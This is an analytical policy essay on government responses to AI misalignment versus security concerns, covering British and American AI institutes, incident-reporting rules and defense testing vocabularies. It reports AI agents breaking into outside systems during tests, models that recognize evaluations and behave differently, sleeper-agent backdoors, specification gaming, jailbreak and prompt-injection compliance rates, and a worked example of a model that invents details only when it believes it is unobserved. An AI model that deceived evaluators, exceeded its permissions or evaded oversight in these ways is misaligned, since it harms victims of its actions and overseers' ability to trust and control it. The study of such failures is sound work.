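Suppose a government institute has 100 researchers, 20 of whom study misalignment, and adds a team of 25 to study crime. The share working on misalignment falls from 20 to 16 percent, but there is no displacement if all 20 still work on it and nobody had planned to hire more. If the director moved five of them to the new team, the displacement is five. If the government had planned to hire ten more misalignment researchers and hired the crime specialists instead, the displacement is ten, although nobody changed jobs. If ministers funded ten more misalignment researchers only because they had come to see AI as a security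 matter, the displacement is minus ten.

Nobody can observe how much attention misalignment would have received without concern about theft and espionage, but an investigator can estimate it from earlier trends, similar institutions, or what officials wrote when they made their decisions. Even if misalignment received less than that estimate, concern about espionage may not be the cause. An institute might lose its misalignment researchers to a budget cut or a quarrel with the president.

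### The British institute

Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that when Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the institute's aims included studying AI-assisted weapons and the possibility of humanity losing control of a superintelligence. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the examples of risks AISI would study are all forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also created a team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

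In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and said the country could not afford to ignore them. He repeated the warning in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The press release ten days before the statement was narrower, and anyone who read only that could conclude that misalignment had been displaced, although Kyle promised in it that the institute's work "won't change".

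AISI's later work matches the broader account. "Lessons from a Chimp", a critique of research on scheming by AISI researchers, came out five months after the change of name. That same month, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems aligned and under control. Companies and other governments contributed to the fund. Its launch suggests that the government was still interested in misalignment. In 2026, AISI also published a report on misconduct by agents in its own tests.

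This doesn't rule out displacement, since AISI might have spent even more on alignment without the new crime team. But there is no sign that its alignment work shrank, and there is clearer evidence of a loss in work on bias and freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute would not work on either, and that other parts of his department would handle them. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle as saying it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for those harms. AI Now (2025) was concerned instead that the government was turning its attention to the use of advanced AI within defense and national security.

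### The American center and its tests of Chinese models

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American AI with that of adversaries, and look for hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' systems. In an October 2024 memorandum, Biden had told the institute to test whether models could act maliciously on their own, but Lutnick's statement did not mention such testing or loss of control.

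Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) said the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities", away from reducing long-term risks and toward speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed that the institute would continue its core mission under another name. Even under the old name, the institute's published tests of American models, run with its British counterpart in late 2024, had mainly covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. Misalignment had therefore been a smaller part of its work than the word "safety" might suggest.

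The center's best-known publications since then are about Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by outsiders. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, that model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Lutnick described the comparison as "American vs. adversary AI". The main findings also cover performance, cost, Chinese government propaganda and worldwide use, but not whether any model pursued objectives its developers had not intended.

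The center later evaluated other Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, which it placed about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. But its published work may not represent all its work. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, and that new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allowed for tests in classified settings. Some of those tests could have covered misalignment. The center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's alignment work.

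Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. In July, however, the center and AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. One exception is not enough to establish a policy, but this assessment again focused on a Chinese model and included American models only for comparison.

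The center also had little influence on major decisions. Transformer describes it as only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls are designed to keep technology out of foreign hands, and the government's own testers seem to have had little effect on the outcome. Of all the evidence about the center, this comes closest to showing that concern about theft and espionage displaced official attention to misalignment.

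The center also has difficulties that concern about theft does not explain. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the center's. Officials removed one director within days of his appointment in April, partly because of the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned after a few months. With so little money and no permanent leader, the center would struggle to study misalignment even if nobody in Washington worried about espionage.

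### Two proposals in the Senate

Two Senate proposals suggest that AI bills became broader as competition with China intensified, when they should have become narrower if concern about rivals and misuse were pushing misalignment out of legislation. In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues published a framework for preventing extreme risks from AI. They defined those risks as help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, all of which require a person who means harm. They also wanted developers to protect models from theft.

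In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. It covers both loss of control and adversaries' use of AI as a weapon. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) identifies the bill as one of several legal texts that mention loss of control, along with California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California's law also deals with the security of model weights, so it addresses both theft and loss of control.

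Different senators wrote the two proposals, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Introducing a bill is also much easier than passing or funding one. But attention to loss of control seems to have kept growing. Apollo Research, where Stix and colleagues work, lists an Illinois bill, a senator's letter to the executive branch, Senate speeches and debates in the House of Lords, all from 2026.

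### Security measures that also restrain a model

Defenders of weight security can argue that it reduces both dangers. A model that wanted to escape its developer's control might try to copy its weights to other computers, and it would meet many of the same barriers as a thief. RAND's requirements for level 4 include hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Copying 2 terabytes of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. If the hardware allowed only 10 gigabytes a day, it would take 200 days, whether a spy or the model was doing the copying. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether such limits work and how much they would interfere with legitimate use.

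RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) includes protecting model weights among its recommendations to governments. But against misalignment, this protection helps only if a system tries to take its weights elsewhere. OpenAI's agents damaged Hugging Face over the internet and did not need to move their own weights. A misaligned model could also give its developer bad advice for years from inside a level 5 data center.

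Security budgets can also pay for alignment research. The AI Action Plan cites defense needs to justify research on interpretability and control, and Stix and colleagues present loss of control as a threat to national security. Cybersecurity tests also sometimes reveal misaligned behavior. AISI and OpenAI were both running such tests when their agents went beyond what anyone had asked. If governments had not worried about AI-assisted hacking, there might have been fewer of these tests and less evidence that agents behave this way.

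### Secrecy and haste

The two aims conflict most directly over who may examine a model. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless developers limited access to a few dozen people or fewer. In May 2026, Apollo Research argued for giving outside evaluators deeper access to models' internal workings, because ordinary evaluations can be unreliable when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Developers could partly satisfy both demands by following RAND's recommendation that authorized people work with weights only through restricted software, which could let an evaluator study a model without being able to copy it.

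Know-how is harder to share safely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information they need, the central principle for protecting it. At the higher security levels, this could involve isolated facilities and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Researchers often investigate misalignment by tracing a model's behavior back to how people trained it, and compartmentalization could leave nobody with the information to trace it all the way. A developer might accept this drawback for a few methods of great military value, but compartmentalization would be a poor default for findings about how models go wrong.

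Fear of a rival can also shorten testing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares several ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher rate both misuse and loss of control as high risks if the United States continues to regulate lightly. If the government ran a national project to win the race, they think misuse would become a low risk, because fewer people could obtain the technology, but loss of control would remain a high risk. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to advanced AI development, and the ratings are their own judgments. Still, their comparison shows how a policy could protect against thieves and terrorists without making a misaligned system less likely.

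However, racing and guarding against theft are different policies and can conflict. Nevo complains that competition discourages security, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Someone who took theft seriously might therefore want developers to slow down, as would someone who wanted more time to test for misalignment.

### Why the new names prove little

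The British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names within four months of each other, but their work then diverged. The British institute, AISI, began funding alignment research on a larger scale, while the American center published mainly on Chinese models and then largely stopped publishing. If the new names had caused these changes, the two institutes' work should have been more alike. Differences in money and political support explain the divergence better.

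Ministers also choose names to suit an audience. Kyle told the Commons committee that the new name would match what the public expected of such a body. By November 2026 the American center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press reported that the center's staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office, which could affect their work more than the name does.

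The British case is therefore evidence against displacement, at least in absolute terms. The American record is consistent with some loss of official attention to misalignment, but competition with China and disputes within the administration explain that loss better than fear of theft does. Outsiders could judge more confidently if the center disclosed how many of its evaluations tested for harmful behavior that nobody requested, and how many staff worked on those tests before and after June 2025.

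## How governments responded when AI agents broke into real systems

In 2026, AI agents broke into companies and government websites without anyone ordering them to. The official response is evidence of whether security agencies look for an adversary by default.

One of the websites was the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told Australia about the breach 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga. By the article's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October in which agents did something unauthorized during training or testing. About half of the cases affected an outside organization.

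### Learning about a breach

A delay like Australia's can include both the time a developer takes to notice what its agent did and the time it then takes to tell the victim. A reporting deadline shortens only the second, and the first can be long even if nobody is hiding anything. TechRadar reported that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July and that this went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model.

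Anthropic was also slow to discover that its models had breached outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the breaches began as early as April. Anthropic found them in July, when it audited its tests after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. "We actually have no idea how widespread autonomous AI hacking is," said Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI.

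Allen thought the technology had created a new category of risk. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many in the field would see Anthropic's conduct as "sloppy", and that an ordinary cybersecurity company could face lawsuits for similar mistakes. Daniel Remler, formerly of the State Department, warned that the United States would soon face "a Chinese Mythos", a model comparable to one of Anthropic's most capable. Only Remler brought up a foreign rival, and the defenses he wanted would work against agents from either country. These are only three former officials, but their reactions do not suggest that security experts automatically look for an enemy.

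### A definition that excludes attackers

On October 16, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions. The NSA collects electronic intelligence, and CISA, part of DHS, helps defend civilian networks. The agencies called such an event an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term an executive order tells agencies to use for AI.

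National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the agencies' definition of a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The agencies also defined a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

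This definition doesn't require an attacker, and it excludes any event in which investigators find that an attacker gave the agent its instructions. The agencies contrasted a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the harm, with an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The two can overlap, as some examples show.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
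|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's systems to pass a test | Yes | Yes, for the other company |
| An agent steals files because a criminal planted instructions for it | No | Yes |
| An agent makes payments its operator did not authorize | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An agent stays within its limits but gives misleading advice | Probably not | No |

To classify an event this way, an investigator has to establish what people told the agent to do, but not whether the agent has a mind or means harm. This avoids much of the difficulty of scoring an AI system's intent. The definition also includes implicit limits, so it suits AISI's tests, in which nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone.

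Some cases remain hard to classify. Anthropic had told its models to attack targets in what it described as an offline simulation, and they attacked real organizations that they took to be part of the exercise. These attacks could be called uninstructed, because Anthropic never authorized attacks on real organizations, or they could be called Anthropic's mistake, because the models followed their instructions. The developer would usually be the first to choose a description, and calling the attacks its own mistake might spare it from reporting a loss of control, though it would still have to explain its negligence.

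TechRadar calls excluding adversary-directed actions a blind spot. There is a good reason for the exclusion, because a developer needs to fix different things if outsiders hijacked an agent than if the agent exceeded its task unprompted. But a victim often cannot tell which happened. Services Australia, for example, could have seen that something had entered its portal without knowing whether a person had sent it.

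### Precautions borrowed from both fields

The agencies combined security precautions with methods from safety engineering. They advised developers to give agents only the access they need and to expect them to find weaknesses "frequently". They also recommended testing monitoring systems and placing decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not. After an incident, developers should shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and restart only after checking that the containment works. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before training or testing begins.

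Some of the advice would make little sense for a human intruder. Investigators should check important facts with people and with models from outside the family of the model under investigation. METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, relied heavily on a model that had taken part. If an incident happens during training, the response can change the model's character, so developers should also avoid a recovery procedure that rewards the behavior or teaches the model to conceal it.

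The October practices came about three months after the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, but officials had been working toward them for longer. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation from May (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), quotes the 2025 AI Action Plan as calling for preparation in case AI "systems fail", which describes a malfunction with no attacker. By the beginning of May, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies from five countries had listed "behavior risks" among the dangers of AI agents, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026).

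The older approach was narrower. Another NIST presentation, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), notes that an attack on an AI system fits the working definition of an incident that NIST shares with CISA. NIST now plans to revise its incident-response guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would include some harms that occur without a security breach. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, has likewise concluded that existing methods do not adequately address "uncontrollable abnormal behavior". It warns that responders who cannot tell how far a problem extends may shut down more than they need to.

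### Who should tell whom

In voluntary practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to first meet any legal duty to report, such as notifying CISA of cybersecurity incidents. Developers should then send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST's AI center and a new Super Intelligence Security Center at the NSA. They should also notify organizations whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

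The practices are voluntary, so the agencies could not punish a developer under them for waiting 84 days to notify a victim. National Law Review still expects them to become a benchmark, because lawyers and insurers will want to know what a reasonable developer would have done. A court could then hold a company to the practices even though no regulator enforces them, but only after someone had been harmed and sued.

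Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, will require operators of essential services to report serious incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and the White House was still reviewing the rule on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

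The Medicare delay was 28 times as long as that 72-hour limit. However, the American law makes the operator of the essential service responsible for reporting, and an operator cannot report a breach it hasn't noticed. A Senate bill would extend the duty to large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, which would have to report security incidents within 72 hours. But a reporting deadline would not make a company notice its agent's actions sooner.

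CISA also revised its incident form in November. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) explains that organizations use the form to report whether an incident involved malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider threat. They describe what they saw using terms from a catalog of attacker techniques. CISA wants to compare reports and identify attacks that belong to the same campaign.

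A victim of an AI agent could complete much of this form accurately, since the agent's actions may look like a hacker's. By comparing forms, CISA might discover that one developer's agents had reached several organizations. But an analyst who read only the form would probably assume that a person was responsible. The October practices call for developers to explain both what an agent compromised and why it acted as it did. Someone would therefore have to connect the victim's report of the effects with the developer's explanation of the cause.

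### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump gave the job of improving these arrangements to the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the force and leads it with Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Townhall says the four will review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other failures of AI systems.

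Clayton has 120 days to deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role in overseeing it. The report is due on February 1, 2027, if the 120 days run from Trump's announcement on October 4. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the White House formally established the group for 120 days at its first meeting, on October 15, which would take its work to February 12.

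At that meeting the leaders set up three committees: one on reporting and response, led by Michael; one on critical infrastructure, led by Kupor; and one on law enforcement and responsibility, led by Ferguson. Michael is to develop ways for AI companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications". The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, led by David Sacks, will conduct the force's risk study. The meeting produced no findings about the incidents.

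Clayton, the intelligence chief in charge of the task force, regards staying ahead of foreign rivals as a priority, but on October 17 he concentrated on American developers. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says the force is considering mandatory incident reports. He gave the example of Anthropic, whose agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said officials immediately told the company to help those affected and keep it from happening again.

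Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He rejected the idea that a system's autonomy excuses its developer. This treats the agent as a product with a maker, rather than as an enemy or a natural hazard, and gives officials a company to question even if that company isn't hostile.

Much of the response runs through security institutions. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, Michael works at the Pentagon, and the NSA is one of two places to send voluntary reports. These institutions have relevant skills, but developers may hesitate to tell an intelligence agency everything about their mistakes, and outside researchers may never see the reports. NIST's involvement and Ferguson's committee provide some balance.

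### The November outages

A month later, officials faced a series of failures that many people did blame on an attacker. The main ones happened over six days.

| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft's email and office services | A software bug, extra traffic and reduced server capacity |
| November 13 | Communications between US air traffic control centers | A faulty router |
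| November 16 | Some JPMorgan Chase banking services | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple's iCloud and payment services | An internal update |
| November 17 | The NSA's internal classified network | Problems during maintenance |

Microsoft's outage lasted nearly a day. The company found no evidence of a cyberattack or interference by AI, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17*. The air traffic failure stopped departures nationwide for about four and a half hours. The Federal Aviation Administration said airlines canceled about 12,500 flights that day, not all because of the stoppage.

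*Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) reports that rumors of a worldwide cyberattack had already spread online, and that some people in the United States and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies. Senator Josh Hawley said that if the outages were a coincidence, they were the greatest in history. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence that hackers, criminals or another state were involved, and Clayton saw no signs of a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, according to *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98 percent certain that the outages were not caused by a cyberattack.

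Officials had good reason to check for an attacker, and the available explanations suggest they were right not to find one. But a series of failures can also have a shared cause, without being either an attack or a coincidence. Suppose major outages normally occur at random about once a week. The chance of six or more in one week would be about 0.06 percent. If companies were changing their systems so quickly that the rate rose to three a week, the chance would be about 8 percent, or 140 times as high.

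AI may have contributed to some of the outages by making people hurry to repair their systems, without any agent breaking into anything. Clayton attributed the NSA outage to patches for a flaw that someone had discovered using AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Senator Mark Warner argues that AI lets people find weaknesses in huge numbers of systems at once, which puts pressure on organizations to repair them all immediately. But hurried repairs cannot explain all the failures. Microsoft traced its bug to July and its overload to rerouted traffic, and the air traffic failure seems to have begun with old or faulty equipment.

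Trump's response to the outages was "It's fine." Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected that the absence of an attack was not reassuring, because systems that fail so easily by accident would also be easy to attack. The canceled flights alone probably disrupted more lives than all the break-ins by AI agents that year. An official who dismisses an outage because it was "not a cyberattack" makes the error that critics find in Singer's formula, which gives a danger without hostile intent a score of zero. The administration had avoided that error in October, when its agencies wrote a definition for incidents with no attacker.

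### Where nobody has to report

The October practices mainly concern training and testing, where most of the known incidents occurred, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy agents. TechRadar complains that none of the outside victims belonged to the intended audience. This is somewhat unfair, since the agencies ask developers to notify victims. But the practices give a hospital or a software company little help in detecting an agent when the agent's developer has not noticed it.

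Incident reports also do not automatically reach other countries. An American developer's agent breached an Australian portal, and a British institute's agents, running on American models, targeted a public software project. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for a common international record of failures and near misses that gives comparable details of each agent's task, the limit it crossed and the effects. Without one, a developer could repeat a mistake that investigators in another country had already explained.

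Incident reporting also depends on someone recognizing that an AI agent has crossed a limit. People can recognize break-ins because computer systems have boundaries and keep logs. A misaligned model that slants its research advice but uses only its permitted access might never trigger a report. Passive loss of control might not trigger one either.

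## What is kept and lost when misalignment is described in defense terms

In October 2026, American agencies coined the term "SI control incident" for an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. Many people who want the Pentagon to take misalignment seriously have instead described it in terms the department already uses. Defense officials routinely reject missiles that fail too often, vehicles untested in realistic conditions, and electronics that an enemy may have altered. If misalignment resembles one of these problems, officials already have the staff, contracts and legal powers to deal with it.

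### Misalignment as poor reliability

Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) bases its case on two principles in the Pentagon's existing AI policy, reliability and governability, and a scheming model falls short on both. The paper calls a model reliable if it tends to behave as its developers or users intend, and governable if they can control it and switch it off when necessary.

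Apollo Research then fits its tests into how the Pentagon buys equipment. To judge reliability, agencies would check whether a model disables its oversight, deliberately underperforms or lies about what it has done. To judge governability, they would check whether their safeguards could contain a scheming model that those tests had missed. They would move gradually from controlled to realistic conditions, comparing results with expectations set beforehand. Until the government writes new guidance, Apollo Research wants contracts for prototypes to specify "acceptable failure rates".

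### Three defense vocabularies

A system is unreliable if it fails too often at what it is supposed to do. The defense practice behind this idea is system safety. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) sets out this practice for every kind of military equipment. Engineers look for hazards that could lead to a "mishap", an event that unintentionally causes death, injury or damage. They rate a mishap's severity from negligible to catastrophic and its probability from improbable to frequent. Catastrophic mishaps include any that cause a death or a loss of at least $10 million, and "improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. A catastrophic mishap that will probably happen at some point in a system's life counts as a high risk.

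The department makes an exception for software, because engineers cannot estimate its chance of failure from past data. They instead consider how severe a mishap would be and how much control the software has. Software that operates dangerous hardware with nobody able to step in gets the closest examination, including analysis of its code. This suits AI in one respect, because the amount of scrutiny depends on the system's authority and not on its motives. But reading a neural network's code reveals little about what it will do, because its behavior comes from numbers it learned in training. According to 2023 slides published by NDIA, a defense industry association, the standard had no guidance on AI and was under revision. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page for defense procurement staff, now lists AI and autonomy among the sources of hazard that engineers must assess.

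System safety captures what harm a misaligned system does and how often. Assurance concerns the evidence that a system will behave as required in actual use, and a system is unassured if nobody has good enough grounds to believe that it will. The Pentagon gathers this evidence through developmental testing, which checks a system against its design, and operational testing, which tries it in realistic conditions.

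The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for autonomous weapons. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt to it. Scharre (2023), an analyst of autonomous weapons, points out that the previous version of the directive used the stronger word "ensure". Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", and the armed services must keep monitoring the weapon once it is in use.

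The department defines a failure as any loss of intended function, whether caused by a coding error, enemy jamming or an unexpected situation on the battlefield. A weapon that pursued the wrong objective would count as a failure, although misalignment is not among the listed causes. But the directive covers only weapons, and it excludes cyber capabilities. It would not apply to an AI agent that breaks into enemy networks or one that summarizes intelligence.

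A system is compromised if someone without authority has altered it. Anti-tamper measures make a system's components harder to change or study. Directive 3000.09 calls for such measures and for tests of whether a weapon can resist interference. Supply chain rules, such as Section 3252, which the government used against Anthropic, keep out suppliers an enemy might use to change or study those components. This vocabulary captures concealment, because people who look for tampering expect a compromised system to seem normal until a critical moment.

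### "Off Target"

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote *Off Target* (2026) for officials who use all three vocabularies, but asks them to treat misalignment as a separate problem. CNAS argues that the Pentagon's use of AI has so far depended mainly on what models can do, and will increasingly depend on whether people can trust them. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that supports AI safety research, funded the paper.

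Its example of ordinary unreliability is a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud in 1991 because of a timing error in its software. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can find such errors by tracing a program's rules. CNAS gives three reasons why misalignment is harder to deal with:

- Greater capability can make it worse. A targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong targets will become better at finding them.
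- It may not appear in tests, because a wrong objective can produce the right behavior until conditions change.
- Its errors can add up. An imperfect logistics program wastes some supplies, but a misaligned one may push consistently in the wrong direction and counteract attempts to correct it.

CNAS describes several forms of misalignment. In specification gaming, a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. A robotic arm trained to grasp objects, using human ratings of camera footage, learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The paper's example of goal misgeneralization is the CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Neither system had any idea of deceiving people. CNAS is more concerned about language models, which have learned enough about human goals and deception to recognize their own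 misalignment and hide it.

The evidence on whether greater capability makes the problem worse is mixed. In some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness. But CNAS also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had two models that were especially prone to cheating for rewards, and that the more capable models that followed them misbehaved less.

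Misalignment and tampering can look alike. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. These models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. An enemy could plant something similar, and CNAS says many of the same tools would help detect it and limit the damage. But misalignment can develop during training without an adversary, so an investigator may find harmful behavior and no intruder.

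CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in military use than elsewhere, because war produces unfamiliar situations. Military models may also have to keep secrets and deceive an enemy without deceiving their own side, which is harder to teach than plain honesty. CNAS is most worried about models with advanced hacking skills, because they might copy themselves to outside computers, and about models that help build their successors, because they might pass on their flaws. Directive 3000.09 would cover these models only if they were part of a weapon.

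Its main recommendations are that the government should:

- hire people who understand alignment research, and have the Commerce Department's AI center work on it
- build test environments that closely imitate military systems
- have red teams play the part of a misaligned model, with the same access, and try to do harm without anyone noticing
- fund alignment research that companies neglect
- develop ways for developers to prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets
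- buy from at least two independent developers, so that a single flaw does not affect everything and one company's model can check another's
- support independent evaluators, and arrange security clearances for outside experts before a crisis.

CNAS also warns that officials buying AI could make things worse by rejecting every model whose written reasoning reveals a plan to deceive, because this gives developers an incentive to train models to hide such plans. The models in Baker and colleagues' experiment learned to do this.

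### From wrong answers to permissions

A method published in May 2026 starts from tests that defense agencies can run themselves. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, propose giving a model questions based on the work it will do, then using its wrong answers to decide what to forbid. A benchmark is a standard set of such questions. For each wrong answer that the model gives often enough to matter, the agency lists the resources and permissions the model would need to act on it. It then applies a simple rule:

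permissions to remove = those a wrong answer needs − those the right answer needs

In their example, an AI assistant at an intelligence agency receives 11 pages of handwritten notes from a Top Secret briefing. Only some lines have a classification marking. An analyst cleared only for Secret material asks for a summary. The right response is to leave out the unmarked lines, propose markings for a person to check, and tell the analyst it has done so. The wrong responses are to mark every unmarked line Top Secret, to mark every one Unclassified, or to put unmarked material straight into the summary. The last two could reveal Top Secret information.

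Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions the assistant might have, including reading documents at every level and proposing markings. Only the wrong answers require permission to add markings to the notes or to summarize unmarked lines. Removing these two permissions blocks all three wrong answers but leaves the right one possible. They describe the danger as an insider threat, but they do not need to establish a motive, because the official definition they use covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly".

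The example is a simplified illustration that assumes the agency can enforce the restrictions, and Pistillo and colleagues do not report trying the method on a real model. They also acknowledge that benchmarks can be biased, unrealistic or incomplete, and that a model may recognize one. This last limit is serious because the model could then give only right answers, leaving the agency nothing to restrict. An agency could avoid this by applying the rule to every plausible wrong answer, whether or not the model chose it. That would take more work, but the restrictions would not depend on the model's honesty.

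### One model, three descriptions

Suppose a defense agency wants to buy a model that summarizes intercepted messages. During training, evaluators preferred summaries that looked complete, so the model learned to invent details when a message was garbled. It does this in 5 percent of real summaries but never when it recognizes a test. It recognizes 90 percent of laboratory tests and 50 percent of realistic field exercises. The agency will accept invented details in no more than 1 percent of summaries.

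An official who worries that the model is unreliable orders laboratory trials and counts the errors. The model invents details only in the trials it fails to recognize, so the error rate is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

or 0.5 percent, and the model passes.

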